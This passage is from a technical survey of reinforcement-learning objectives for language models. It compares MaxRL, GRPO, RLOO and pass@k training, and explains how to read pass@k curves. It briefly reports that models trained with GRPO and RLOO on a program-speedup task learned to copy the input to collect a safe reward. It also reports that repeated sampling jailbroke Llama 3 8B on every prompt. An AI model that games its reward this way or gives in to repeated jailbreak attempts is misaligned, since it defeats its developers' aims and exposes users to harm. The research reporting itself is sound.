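*Rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, a simpler and widely used method, samples several answers, discards the wrong ones, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Davis and Recht analysed the case in which each prompt gets a fixed number of attempts and the update averages over the correct ones. That update is MaxRL's estimate without the baseline, so both methods optimise the truncated log-likelihood.

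Their second procedure samples until it has a chosen number B of correct answers, then averages over those. On average, this gives the exact gradient of log p, even with B = 1. A larger B reduces the noise without changing the objective, as extra samples do in REINFORCE, whereas in MaxRL extra samples change the objective. The number of rollouts needed has no upper limit. A prompt with p = 0.001 takes 1,000 rollouts per correct answer on average, and if p = 0, sampling never ends. Davis and Recht point out that one could even do ordinary supervised learning this way, by sampling until the model produces the given label, though it would hardly be practical.

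| Procedure for each prompt | Objective |
|---|---|
| N rollouts, divide by N | pass rate |
| N rollouts, divide by K | log-likelihood, order N |
| N rollouts, divide by K, baseline, skip if K = 0 | log-likelihood, order N − 1 |
| Sample until B successes, divide by B | log-likelihood, exact |

Estimating the likelihood gradient requires averaging over the correct answers to each prompt before averaging across prompts. Suppose a developer samples 100 answers to each of two prompts, gets 90 right on one and 10 right on the other, and fine-tunes on all 100 correct answers pooled together. The easy prompt then has nine times as many examples, and the first update points along the expected-reward gradient instead. Two projects that both describe their method as rejection sampling can therefore be maximising different objectives. Either method matches its objective only while the samples come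 from the current model, so the match gets worse when training makes many passes over an old batch.

Statisticians will recognise sampling until success as a form of *expectation maximisation* (EM), a standard way to maximise a likelihood when part of the data is missing. Here the observed fact is that the answer is correct, and the missing part is the rollout that produced it. EM alternates between two steps. The first finds the distribution q of the missing part given the observed fact, which is the current model's distribution over correct rollouts, m(z)r(z)/p. The second changes the parameters to raise the average of log m(z) under q, with q held fixed. This works because, for any new parameters,

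log p ≥ E_q[ log m(z) ] − E_q[ log q(z) ],

and the two sides are equal at the current parameters. Any change that raises the right-hand side must therefore raise log p as well. With many prompts the same argument covers the average of log p, so an exact EM step can't lower the log-likelihood objective, although it can lower the pass rate on an individual prompt.

Nobody can compute q exactly for a language model, but sampling until success draws from it. Fine-tuning on those draws is the second step, and the whole procedure is Monte Carlo EM. It loses the strict guarantee because a finite sample only approximates q. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* connects MaxRL to Monte Carlo EM but notes that Monte Carlo EM uses samples to approximate one fixed objective, while in MaxRL the number of samples is fixed and determines the objective. Xiong and colleagues credit Yao and colleagues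 with noticing, earlier in 2025, that the EM view of rejection sampling implies a prompt weight of 1/p. Yao and colleagues also worked out that the sampling budget with the least noise is proportional to 1/√p, and the first version of Reinforce-Ada takes its split from this result.

### Going past likelihood at a fixed number of rollouts

MaxRL's update scale of 1 is one choice among many. Davis and Recht show, as does Zheng, that if the factor applied to the correct rollouts depends only on K, the resulting prompt weight is a polynomial in p of degree at most N − 1. Since a polynomial stays finite as p approaches zero while 1/p grows without bound, no rule of this kind can follow the exact log-likelihood at a fixed N.

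Zheng's RL2ML gives such a rule for the whole family of prompt weights p^(−γ), again cut off at the Nth term of a series. The update is the average score of the correct rollouts times the scale

α = Γ(N + γ) Γ(K + 1) / [ Γ(N + 1) Γ(K + γ) ],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The estimate is exactly unbiased for the truncated objective at any γ of zero or more. For N = 8 the scales are:

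| γ | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected reward) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 1 (likelihood) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.8 | 1 |

Setting γ = 1 corresponds to maximum likelihood. When γ is below 1, a group of sampled answers with few successes moves the model less than a group with many. When γ is above 1, a group with a single lucky success moves the model the most.

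Zheng splits the variance of the estimate into a part due to how many rollouts succeeded and a part due to which ones did. Both grow with the square of the scale, so going past likelihood amplifies the least reliable groups. Zheng therefore proposes choosing γ during training instead of fixing it at 1. The choice would weigh the predicted improvement per unit of step length against the noise. Zheng derives the estimator and gives code for it but trains no model.

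### Graded rewards

Some tasks have more than two outcomes. For example, a program can be slightly or much faster than the original. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests replacing the pass rate with the mean reward and maximising its logarithm, which keeps the advantage formula (r − r̂)/r̂. Taking the logarithm changes how much each prompt counts, but rollouts for the same prompt still get credit in proportion to their rewards.

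Tail-Likelihood RL, which applies the logarithm at every threshold of the reward, also changes how credit is divided among a prompt's rollouts. In the estimator that Ramasubramanian and colleagues derive, each threshold has one unit of credit, which the rollouts above it share equally. Suppose three rollouts earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. All three share the credit from 0 to 0.2, the better two share the credit from 0.2 to 0.5, and the best one gets all the credit from 0.5 to 0.9. Their credits are 0.07, 0.22 and 0.62, so the best rollout gets 69% of the total, compared with 56% if credit were proportional to reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, each of the K successes gets credit 1/K, as in MaxRL. The estimate is likewise unbiased for order N, and for order N − 1 when the group's average credit is used as a baseline.

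Ramasubramanian and colleagues compared the method with GRPO and RLOO on four tasks:

- **Drawing a box around an object in a photograph.** With 16 rollouts per image it beat both rivals at 1,024. A version that computed the objective exactly matched or beat standard supervised training on the true boxes.
- **Finding the shortest path through a maze.** The starting models succeeded between 0.01% and about 1% of the time. GRPO and RLOO did not learn reliably from the weakest ones, while Tail-Likelihood RL did. The gap narrowed as the starting models improved.
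- **Clicking the right element on a screen.** It was about level with RLOO on single attempts, but it matched RLOO's pass@1024 with 8 samples for a 3-billion-parameter model and with 4 for a 7-billion-parameter one.
- **Speeding up C++ programs.** The reward was the speed-up, or zero for a program that failed its tests. GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input, which is safe and earns a reward of 1. Their outputs passed the tests more than 98% of the time and were no faster. Tail-Likelihood RL produced more broken programs, but its mean reward was 2.92 and the best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast on average.

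The last result is the most informative about the choice of objective because 2.92 is a mean reward, which RLOO is designed to maximise. RLOO still did worse because it converged on copying before it could learn from the faster programs, which made up only 2.1% of the starting model's attempts.

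## How GRPO, pass@k training and other methods weight easy and hard prompts

RLOO, GRPO and MaxRL all subtract a group's mean reward. GRPO then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, MaxRL divides it by their mean, and RLOO leaves it unchanged. This choice determines how strongly training favours hard prompts over easy ones. Decugis and colleagues list more than two dozen methods for right-or-wrong rewards, most of which follow the gradient of some increasing function F of the pass rate p. The slope of F is the prompt weight w(p), so these methods can be compared by plotting one curve for each.

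### Reading the weight off the advantages

Suppose a rollout's advantage depends only on whether the rollout is correct and on how many of the other N − 1 rollouts for the prompt are correct. Call that number s. Let the advantage be b_s for a correct rollout and a_s for a wrong one. The other rollouts are independent of this one, so for a fixed s its average contribution to the update is

b_s ∇p + a_s ∇(1 − p) = (b_s − a_s) ∇p.

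Averaging over s, which follows a binomial distribution with N − 1 draws, gives

w(p) = E[ b_s − a_s ].

The prompt weight is therefore the average gap between a rollout's advantage if it is right and its advantage if it is wrong. Davis and Recht prove this for any group size. In a very large group, the share of successes is p, so subtracting the mean gives a gap of (1 − p) − (−p) = 1. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), changes the gap to 1/√(p(1 − p)), while dividing by the mean instead changes it to 1/p. Integrating the weight gives F.

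| Method (large groups) | F(p) | w(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, Dr. GRPO | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| Power family, γ = 0.5 | 2√p | 1/√p | 10 | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| Likelihood (MaxRL) | log p | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Mean subtracted, divided by variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 101 | 4 | 101 |
| Pass@8 training | 1 − (1 − p)^8 | 8(1 − p)^7 | 7.46 | 0.063 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
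| GRPO times (1 − p) | arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)) | √((1 − p)/p) | 9.95 | 1 | 0.10 |

Changing the learning rate can offset any constant factor, so only the ratios within a row matter. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that Dr. GRPO's advantages are RLOO's multiplied by (N − 1)/N. The power family is Zheng's set of weights p^(−γ).

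### What GRPO maximises

GRPO, the usual baseline in this field, weights prompts differently from plain expected reward. Compared with a prompt that has a 50% pass rate, a prompt with a 1% pass rate gets the same weight under expected reward, 5 times the weight under GRPO and 50 times the weight under maximum likelihood. If p is the pass rate, GRPO's weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)). On hard prompts 1 − p is close to 1, so this weight is close to 1/√p, the geometric mean of the expected-reward weight, 1, and the likelihood weight, 1/p.

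GRPO differs from both on easy prompts. It gives a prompt with a 99% pass rate 5 times the weight of one with a 50% pass rate, while maximum likelihood gives it half the weight. Raising a pass rate from 98% to 99% increases GRPO's objective as much as raising one from 1% to 2%. Under maximum likelihood, going from 1% to 2% increases the objective 68 times as much as going from 98% to 99%.

An experiment that finds MaxRL better than GRPO therefore compares likelihood with a method whose weighting is halfway between expected reward and likelihood on hard prompts, and quite different from likelihood on easy ones. Testing likelihood against expected reward requires RLOO or Dr. GRPO as the baseline.

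Statisticians have long used the arcsine function to stabilize variance. The share of successes in N attempts has variance p(1 − p)/N, but 2 arcsin of the square root of that share has variance of about 1/N whatever p is. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out the connection but leave open whether it makes training more stable. Davis and Recht note that implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and that the larger this constant is, the closer GRPO comes to expected reward.

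### Prompt weight and the size of the update

A large weight does not always mean a large update, because ∇p itself carries the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks near 0 and 1. Each method therefore multiplies ∇S − ∇F, the contrast between the average scores of successful and failed rollouts, by w(p) p(1 − p):

| Method | Multiplier | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
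| GRPO | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Pass@8 training | 8p(1 − p)^8 | 0.074 | 0.016 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

GRPO gives a prompt the model solves 1% of the time five times the weight of one it solves half the time, but only a fifth of the update. Two common descriptions of GRPO are therefore compatible. It over-weights very easy and very hard prompts compared with expected reward, but it still learns most from prompts the model solves half the time.

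Bay and Yearick prove an exact version for a single group of any size. The GRPO update equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average score of the correct rollouts and the average score of the wrong ones. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the multiplier would be the standard deviation squared.

They then applied the large-group formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's pass rates over 64 attempts per problem. Problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would supply 13.9% of the total update under expected reward and 24.7% under GRPO. The share from problems with pass rates between 40% and 60% would fall from 22.8% to 17.5%. These figures assume that the contrast has the same length for every prompt, which is not guaranteed in a real network.

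### Training on pass@k

Training on pass@k itself seems natural if users will sample k answers and keep a correct one. Pass@k weights each prompt by k(1 − p)^(k−1), which a training method has to estimate from samples. With exactly k rollouts per prompt, a method by Tang and colleagues (2025) gives a rollout credit only if it is the group's only success. This produces the factor (1 − p)^(k−1), the probability that the other k − 1 rollouts all fail.

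Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, extend this to any group size N of at least k. They consider every possible set of k rollouts from the group. A set earns 1 if it contains a correct answer, and each of its members receives that reward. Every rollout belongs to a fraction k/N of the sets. A correct rollout makes all of its sets succeed, so its reward is k/N. A wrong one belongs to a successful set only when one of its companions is correct. If c rollouts in the group are correct, its reward is

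(k/N) [ 1 − C(N − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(N − 1, k − 1) ],

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n.

This is unbiased by the gap argument. A rollout's reward for being right exceeds its reward for being wrong by k/N times the share of companion sets that contain no success. That share averages (1 − p)^(k−1), so summing over the N rollouts gives k(1 − p)^(k−1), the weight of pass@k.

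Wrong rollouts get a positive reward here, which Walder and Karkhanis say encourages exploration. On average, only the gap between the rewards for right and wrong rollouts matters, so a baseline can remove the shared part. In their experiments, they subtracted the reward each set would have earned without the rollout being scored. A rollout then gets credit only for sets in which no other rollout succeeds. With N = 8 and k = 4, a lone success gets 0.5, two successes get 0.29 each, four get 0.057 each, and six or more get 0.

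Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer than k rollouts, so training on pass@64 with an unbiased estimate requires at least 64 rollouts per prompt.

Chen and colleagues (2025) start from GRPO instead. They also reward sets of k rollouts, but they standardise the sets' rewards the way GRPO standardises the rewards of single rollouts. Each rollout's advantage is then the average over the sets that contain it. They call this the *analytic advantage* because a closed formula gives it without drawing any sets. If R is the group's estimated pass@k and p̂ is its share of correct rollouts, a correct rollout gets an advantage of √((1 − R)/R), and a wrong one gets −p̂/(1 − p̂) times that.

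This construction adjusts advantages without stating an objective. Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that it has one all the same, at least in large groups. Any method of this kind produces an average update of the form

ω₊(p) ∇S − ω₋(p) ∇F,

where ω₊ and ω₋ are the total weights on the correct and the wrong rollouts. Since p∇S = ∇p and (1 − p)∇F = −∇p, the update equals

[ ω₊(p)/p + ω₋(p)/(1 − p) ] ∇p.

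The bracket depends only on p, so integrating it with respect to p gives a function that the method implicitly maximises. For the analytic advantage, that function is (2/k) arcsin √(pass@k), which is GRPO's function applied to pass@k and divided by k. When k = 1, it is the same as GRPO's function.

Conversely, for any smooth F, if each rollout gets the advantage F′(p̂)(r − p̂), training with large groups performs gradient ascent on F. With small groups, the gradient estimate is usually biased because p̂ is computed from the same rollouts.

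The two ways of training for pass@k weight prompts differently. Compare a prompt the model solves 1% of the time with one it solves 50% of the time. At k = 8, the harder prompt gets 119 times the weight of the easier one under direct training and 28 times under the analytic advantage.

### Why a fixed k abandons easier prompts

Those high ratios come mostly from the denominator, because pass@8 training nearly removes the weight of medium prompts. Likelihood instead raises the weight of hard ones. At p = 0.5, the model already has a 99.6% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, so pass@8 can barely improve. The pass@8 weight falls below that of expected reward once p exceeds 26%, and at 50% it is a sixteenth as large. The pass@k update is largest at p = 1/(k + 1), which is 11% for k = 8 and 1.5% for k = 64.

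In the one-parameter model from earlier, pass@8 training slows abruptly as a prompt's success rate rises. Going from 1% to 50% takes 39 time units, compared with 108 under expected reward and 5.6 under likelihood. Going from 50% to 90% takes about 2 million, compared with 13.3 and 10.2. In a real model, training on other prompts may also improve a prompt stuck near 50%, but its own gradient will hardly help. That success rate is a serious failure for a user who gets only one attempt.

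The likelihood gradient avoids the problem because it includes the pass@1 term along with all the others, so its weight is at least 1 for every prompt.

Several methods try to repair pass@k training by changing the emphasis as prompts get easier:

- Walder and Karkhanis anneal k, lowering it in the course of training.
- Chen and colleagues blend two advantages, giving the pass@k version a share p̂ and the GRPO version a share 1 − p̂. Thrampoulidis and colleagues found that unless k is small relative to N, the pass@k part contributes almost nothing, and the blend is nearly GRPO multiplied by 1 − p̂. The developers of the Kimi 1.5 model arrived at much the same weighting by sampling each problem in proportion to 1 − p̂.
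- Decugis and colleagues use the weight (1 − p)^(α−1). For a whole number α this is pass@α training divided by α, but α can also be a fraction. Their FADE method keeps resetting α so that the update is largest at the model's current average pass rate. An average of 25% gives α = 3, and an average of 50% gives α = 1, which is expected reward.

### Small groups flatten the weights

The weights in the first table assume very large groups, and real training often uses 8 or 16 rollouts per prompt. In a group of 8, the gap between GRPO's advantages for a right and a wrong rollout is never more than 2.65, so its prompt weight can't reach 10 on any prompt. Applying the exact formula to small groups gives these ratios between the weight of a 1% prompt and that of a 50% prompt:

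| Method | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1.4 | 1.9 | 5 |
| MaxRL | 3.4 | 7.0 | 50 |
| Direct pass@8 training | 119 | 119 | 119 |

With 8 rollouts, GRPO weights hard prompts relative to medium ones almost as expected reward does. MaxRL still gives hard prompts more weight than medium ones, but the difference is much smaller than 1/p weighting would produce. Direct pass@k training keeps its ratio of hard-prompt to medium-prompt weight because its estimator is unbiased at every permitted group size.

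Groups in which every rollout gets the same mark contribute nothing to the gradient, which causes much of the flattening. Bay and Yearick calculated that such groups would make up 44% of groups of 8 on Big-Math and 17% of groups of 64. At p = 0.05, GRPO with 8 rollouts achieves 54% of its large-group gradient. Reaching 95% takes 69 rollouts, compared with 11 at p = 0.5. Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 prompts with one independent parameter each, in groups of 8. Prompts at the extremes supplied 17.0% of the update under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO, a much smaller difference than the large-group formulas predict.

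DAPO, another GRPO variant, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more to fill the batch. If the new groups come from other prompts, the relative weights of prompts stay the same, because the discarded groups would have contributed zero. Resampling the same prompt until it produces a mixed group raises that prompt's weight.

Decugis and colleagues make a similar calculation for MaxRL. As p rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the weight 1/p falls by a factor of 10, while MaxRL's weight falls by a factor of 3 with 8 rollouts and 5.4 with 16. The weight (1 − p)^(α−1) falls by the same factors at α ≈ 2.7 and α ≈ 3.6 respectively, so over this range MaxRL behaves roughly like training on pass@3 or pass@4. On easy prompts the two methods differ, because MaxRL's weight stays close to 1 while (1 − p)^(α−1) falls towards zero.

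### Where the single objective breaks down

The objective alone doesn't determine how training will go. Plain REINFORCE and Dr. GRPO both give every prompt a weight of 1 and differ only in their baseline. In one comparison by Decugis and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter model, REINFORCE reached 29.4% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and Dr. GRPO reached 37.4%. The optimiser may partly explain the gap. If a group's advantages don't add up to zero, they leave a small gradient on every token the model did not sample, and Adam's rescaling can turn that gradient into a substantial update.

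The derivation of w(p) also assumes that every rollout comes from the current model. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller GRPO objective, which allows several updates on one batch. It multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and *clips* that ratio so that a token stops contributing once its probability has moved far enough in the favoured direction. On the first update, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. After that, the gradient depends on how far each token's probability has moved, which the pass rate doesn't determine.

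This version of GRPO also averages over the tokens of each rollout. This shrinks the scores of long answers, so the update doesn't follow ∇p exactly, even on the first step. Thrampoulidis and colleagues argue that current systems often stay close to the fresh-sample case, but Decugis and colleagues allowed rollouts to be up to 30 or 48 training steps old in their experiments.

Some developers add a penalty for drifting from the base model, proportional to the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities. The result can still be a single objective, but it isn't a function of the pass rate, because two models with the same pass rates can have drifted by different amounts. With the penalty, it is also no longer true that every increasing function of the pass rate leads to the same solution on a single prompt. For example, if a fully flexible model starts at p = 0.001 and the penalty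 coefficient is 0.2, the best pass rate is 13% under expected reward and 66% under likelihood. That coefficient was chosen to make the effect visible. Decugis and colleagues used 0.001 in one of their three set-ups and no penalty in the other two, and at 0.001 both optima are practically 100%.

Graded rewards cause a deeper problem, which Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, describe. Suppose answers can score 0, 1 or 2, and let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities of scoring at least 1 and at least 2. The mean reward is P₁ + P₂, so with large groups the GRPO update is

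(∇P₁ + ∇P₂) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. An update is the gradient of some function of P₁ and P₂ only if the coefficient of ∇P₁ changes with P₂ at the same rate as the coefficient of ∇P₂ changes with P₁. Mathematicians call this a curl condition. Both coefficients here are 1/σ, so σ would have to respond equally to P₁ and P₂. It doesn't, because turning a 0 into a 1 changes the spread of rewards differently from turning a 1 into a 2. GRPO on graded rewards is therefore not maximising any function of these probabilities, and where it ends up can depend on the path it takes.

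Patel and colleagues state that MaxRL fails the same test. Its failure comes from small groups. As groups grow, the MaxRL update approaches the gradient of the logarithm of the mean reward, which is a proper objective.

Patel and colleagues address this by splitting the score into right-or-wrong questions, such as whether the answer scored at least 1 and whether it scored at least 2. They compute an advantage for each question and add up the results. The objective is then a sum of increasing functions, one for each question. Tail-Likelihood RL uses the same decomposition with the logarithm. Patel and colleagues tested their method with AI graders that scored answers from 1 to 10, and average scores on three benchmarks rose by 1.2% to 3.3% relative to ordinary GRPO or MaxRL. They also changed how much each threshold counts, so the gain may not come from having a single objective.

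## What a pass@k curve measures

A pass@k curve plots pass@k against the number of attempts, k. Much of the evidence about how reinforcement learning changes a model comes from comparing these curves before and after training. Interpreting the comparisons requires knowing what makes a curve rise and which attempts count as successes.

The obvious way to measure one point is to make k attempts at each problem and count the problems with at least one success, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, drew a larger number n of samples per problem, counted the c correct ones and used

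pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all k-sample subsets that contain no correct sample. Suppose 2 of 5 samples are correct and k = 3. Of the 10 possible subsets, only one consists of the three wrong samples, so the estimate is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

This estimate is unbiased because each subset consists of k independent attempts. Putting the observed pass rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 0.784 here, and this method underestimates pass@k on average. Because (1 − p)^k is convex, random errors in the observed pass rate raise the average estimate of the chance that all k attempts fail. For a problem whose true pass rate is 1%, pass@100 is 63%, but this method gives 47% on average with 100 samples.

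The right-hand end of a curve needs the most caution because, when k = n, the estimate for each problem is either 1 or 0. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), for example, draws 256 samples and plots the curve up to k = 256. On a set of 30 problems, such as AIME 2024, one lucky success would move that last point by 3.3 percentage points.

A curve also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A curve measured at one temperature therefore understates what the model can do at some values of k.

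### Why two curves can cross

A benchmark's pass@k is 1 − E[ (1 − p)^k ], where E is now the average over prompts. For k above 1, it depends on how the pass rates are spread as well as on their mean. The exact values of pass@k for every k would determine the whole distribution of pass rates, because the averages of (1 − p)^k are the moments of the failure rate. They would not show which prompt has which pass rate, so two models can have identical curves and solve different problems.

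This example uses two new models, C and D. Model C has p = 0.9 on half the prompts and p = 0 on the rest. Model D has p = 0.3 on every prompt.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model D | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.997 |

C is clearly better for a user with one attempt, but D overtakes it with two attempts. C's curve is flat after that because more attempts can't help with prompts it never solves, and it has almost nothing left to gain on the others.

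Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain that the pass@k curves of trained models and their base models cross because training pushes some pass rates towards 1 and lowers others, which raises pass@1 but reduces coverage. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* recommends reporting the full curve, since pass@1 and coverage can move in opposite directions.

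### Prompts near zero and power laws

With k attempts, the model will almost certainly solve prompts with pass rates far above 1/k and is very unlikely to solve those with pass rates far below it. Doubling k helps most on prompts that the model has a 50% chance of solving in k attempts, which at k = 64 means a pass rate of about 1.1%. Each further doubling helps most on harder prompts, so the curve's slope at large k depends on how many prompts have pass rates close to zero.

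In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from open models. On MATH, a set of mostly competition-level maths problems, the very small Pythia-160M model solved 0.27% of problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. For most models and tasks, the logarithm of coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) was roughly proportional to k raised to a fixed power (a power law). The fit was poorer for formal proofs.

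Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this power law is puzzling, because the chance of failing all k attempts at any single problem falls exponentially with k, and so eventually faster than any power law. They confirmed the exponential fall on individual problems, then proved that the distribution of pass rates across problems can explain the power law. If the density of pass rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1) for some b above 0, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls like k^(−b) at large k. Conversely, under mild conditions, a power law in the curve implies that the density has this shape near zero.

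The table compares two hypothetical models, each with an average pass rate of 10%. One has p = 0.1 on every prompt. The other's pass rates follow a beta distribution with b = 0.5, so many of them are close to zero.

| Attempts | Unsolved, all prompts at 10% | Unsolved, pass rates spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 20% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 6.5% |

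In the last column, ten times as many attempts eventually cut the unsolved share by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10. The chance that any given prompt stays unsolved falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the unsolved share falls more slowly because there are always harder prompts left.

The power law fails when the pass rates lack this tail. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied jailbreaking, in which a user repeatedly tries to get a harmful answer from a model. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave a harmful answer to every prompt within the sampling budget, and its curve rose faster than a power law. If some pass rates are exactly zero, the curve levels off below 100%. All the Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested scored zero on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

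No finite sample can prove that a pass rate is zero, so calling a problem "unsolvable" can only mean that it is unsolvable within some number of attempts. After 128 failures in a row, the pass rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence, and at that rate 256 new attempts would have a 99.7% chance of at least one success.

Extrapolation has a similar limit. Decugis and colleagues note that a slope fitted to the measured part of a curve is only an effective slope, which may differ from the true exponent near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues get better forecasts by fitting a distribution to the pass rates. On synthetic data, this reduced the relative error in the exponent about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the curve. This method still requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution where pass rates are too small to measure.

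### Variety, guesses and flawed reasoning

For one prompt, pass@k depends only on the pass rate p. The model in the 17 × 24 example had three paths to the right answer and a pass rate of 10%. A model that used only one of those paths but had the same pass rate would have the same pass@k at every k. Pass@k therefore doesn't measure variety among correct solutions.

Variety in a model's answers affects the curve indirectly, by changing pass rates. A model that always gives the same answer to a prompt has a pass rate of 0 or 1 on that prompt, so its curve is flat. A flat curve can be a sign that the model repeats itself, but a rising curve doesn't show that it can produce correct answers by several methods.

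A more serious problem is that some successes are guesses. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. The base model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts, but picking one of the 30 values at random would give 97% with just 100 attempts. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 12% of its problems at k = 128 and 64% at k = 1,024. Models don't guess uniformly, but these figures show that a single correct answer at large k can be weak evidence that a model knows how to solve the problem.

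Guessing inflates pass@k even more on multiple-choice problems. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) gives a simple model in which a language model always answers some questions correctly and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. With four options and 40% accuracy, it always answers 20% of the questions correctly, and half of its correct answers are lucky guesses. If it guesses afresh each time, its pass@16 is 99%. The evaluation in *ProxyThinker* (2025), a paper on visual reasoning, left out multiple-choice problems for this reason.

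Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, treat code as the safer test because a program is very unlikely to pass all its unit tests by luck. For maths, they checked the reasoning by hand. Of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one sound solution among the samples. Brown and colleagues graded 105 correct GSM8K answers by hand and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. Guessing was evidently not the main source of success on these problems, but GSM8K is easy, and checking thousands of long solutions by hand is impractical.

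Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, automate the check. Their metric, *CoT-pass@k*, counts a sample only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. The estimator is the same, except that c is the number of samples that meet both conditions. If only one of the two samples with correct answers in the earlier example also has correct reasoning, the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

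Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each solution several times, and they reported results under three rules, which required one approval, a majority, or unanimous approval. Under this metric, the trained model they studied stayed ahead of its base model on AIME at every k up to 1,024, although the two models' ordinary pass@k curves met or crossed.

The judge's mistakes also accumulate as k grows. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a prompt 5% of the time, always by bad reasoning, and the judge wrongly approves 5% of those solutions. The apparent pass rate is then 0.25%, which gives a CoT-pass@1024 of 92%. Requiring several approvals lowers this risk if the judge's errors are independent, but it may also reject sound solutions. CoT-pass@k is therefore most convincing at moderate k, or when the strict and lenient rules agree.

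### Requiring a minimum pass rate

Another approach is to ignore successes that are too rare. Dragoi and colleagues define *Cover@τ* as the share of problems with a pass rate of at least τ. Model C's Cover@τ is 50% for any τ up to 0.9, while model D's is 100% up to 0.3 and 0% above that. The two curves show directly that D solves more problems and C solves its problems more reliably.

Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ:

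pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

At k = 1 all thresholds count equally, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero. The average threshold under these weights is 1/(k + 1), which falls from 50% for pass@1 to 1.5% for pass@64. At large k, a model can therefore score well with success rates just above zero on many problems, and it gains almost nothing more by solving them reliably.

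The threshold has to be well above the rate of lucky guesses, which is 3.3% with 30 equally likely answers and 25% with four options. How far above depends partly on how many attempts the user can make. Wang and colleagues call a problem feasible if its pass rate is at least 12.5%, the rate at which eight attempts produce one success on average. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is only 66%.

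### When pass@k becomes usable performance

Yue and colleagues use pass@k to find the limits of what a model can solve, and they say they are not measuring practical utility. In practice, somebody has to pick the right answer out of the k samples. Pass@k is the score of a system that always picks a correct answer when the samples contain one.

The gap can be large. A version of Codex that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned further solved 37.7% of their programming problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the unit tests to pick the answer, but only 44.5% when they picked the sample with the model's highest average log-probability per token. The 77.5% figure depends on the same tests that determine the score, which a programmer with a new task wouldn't have.

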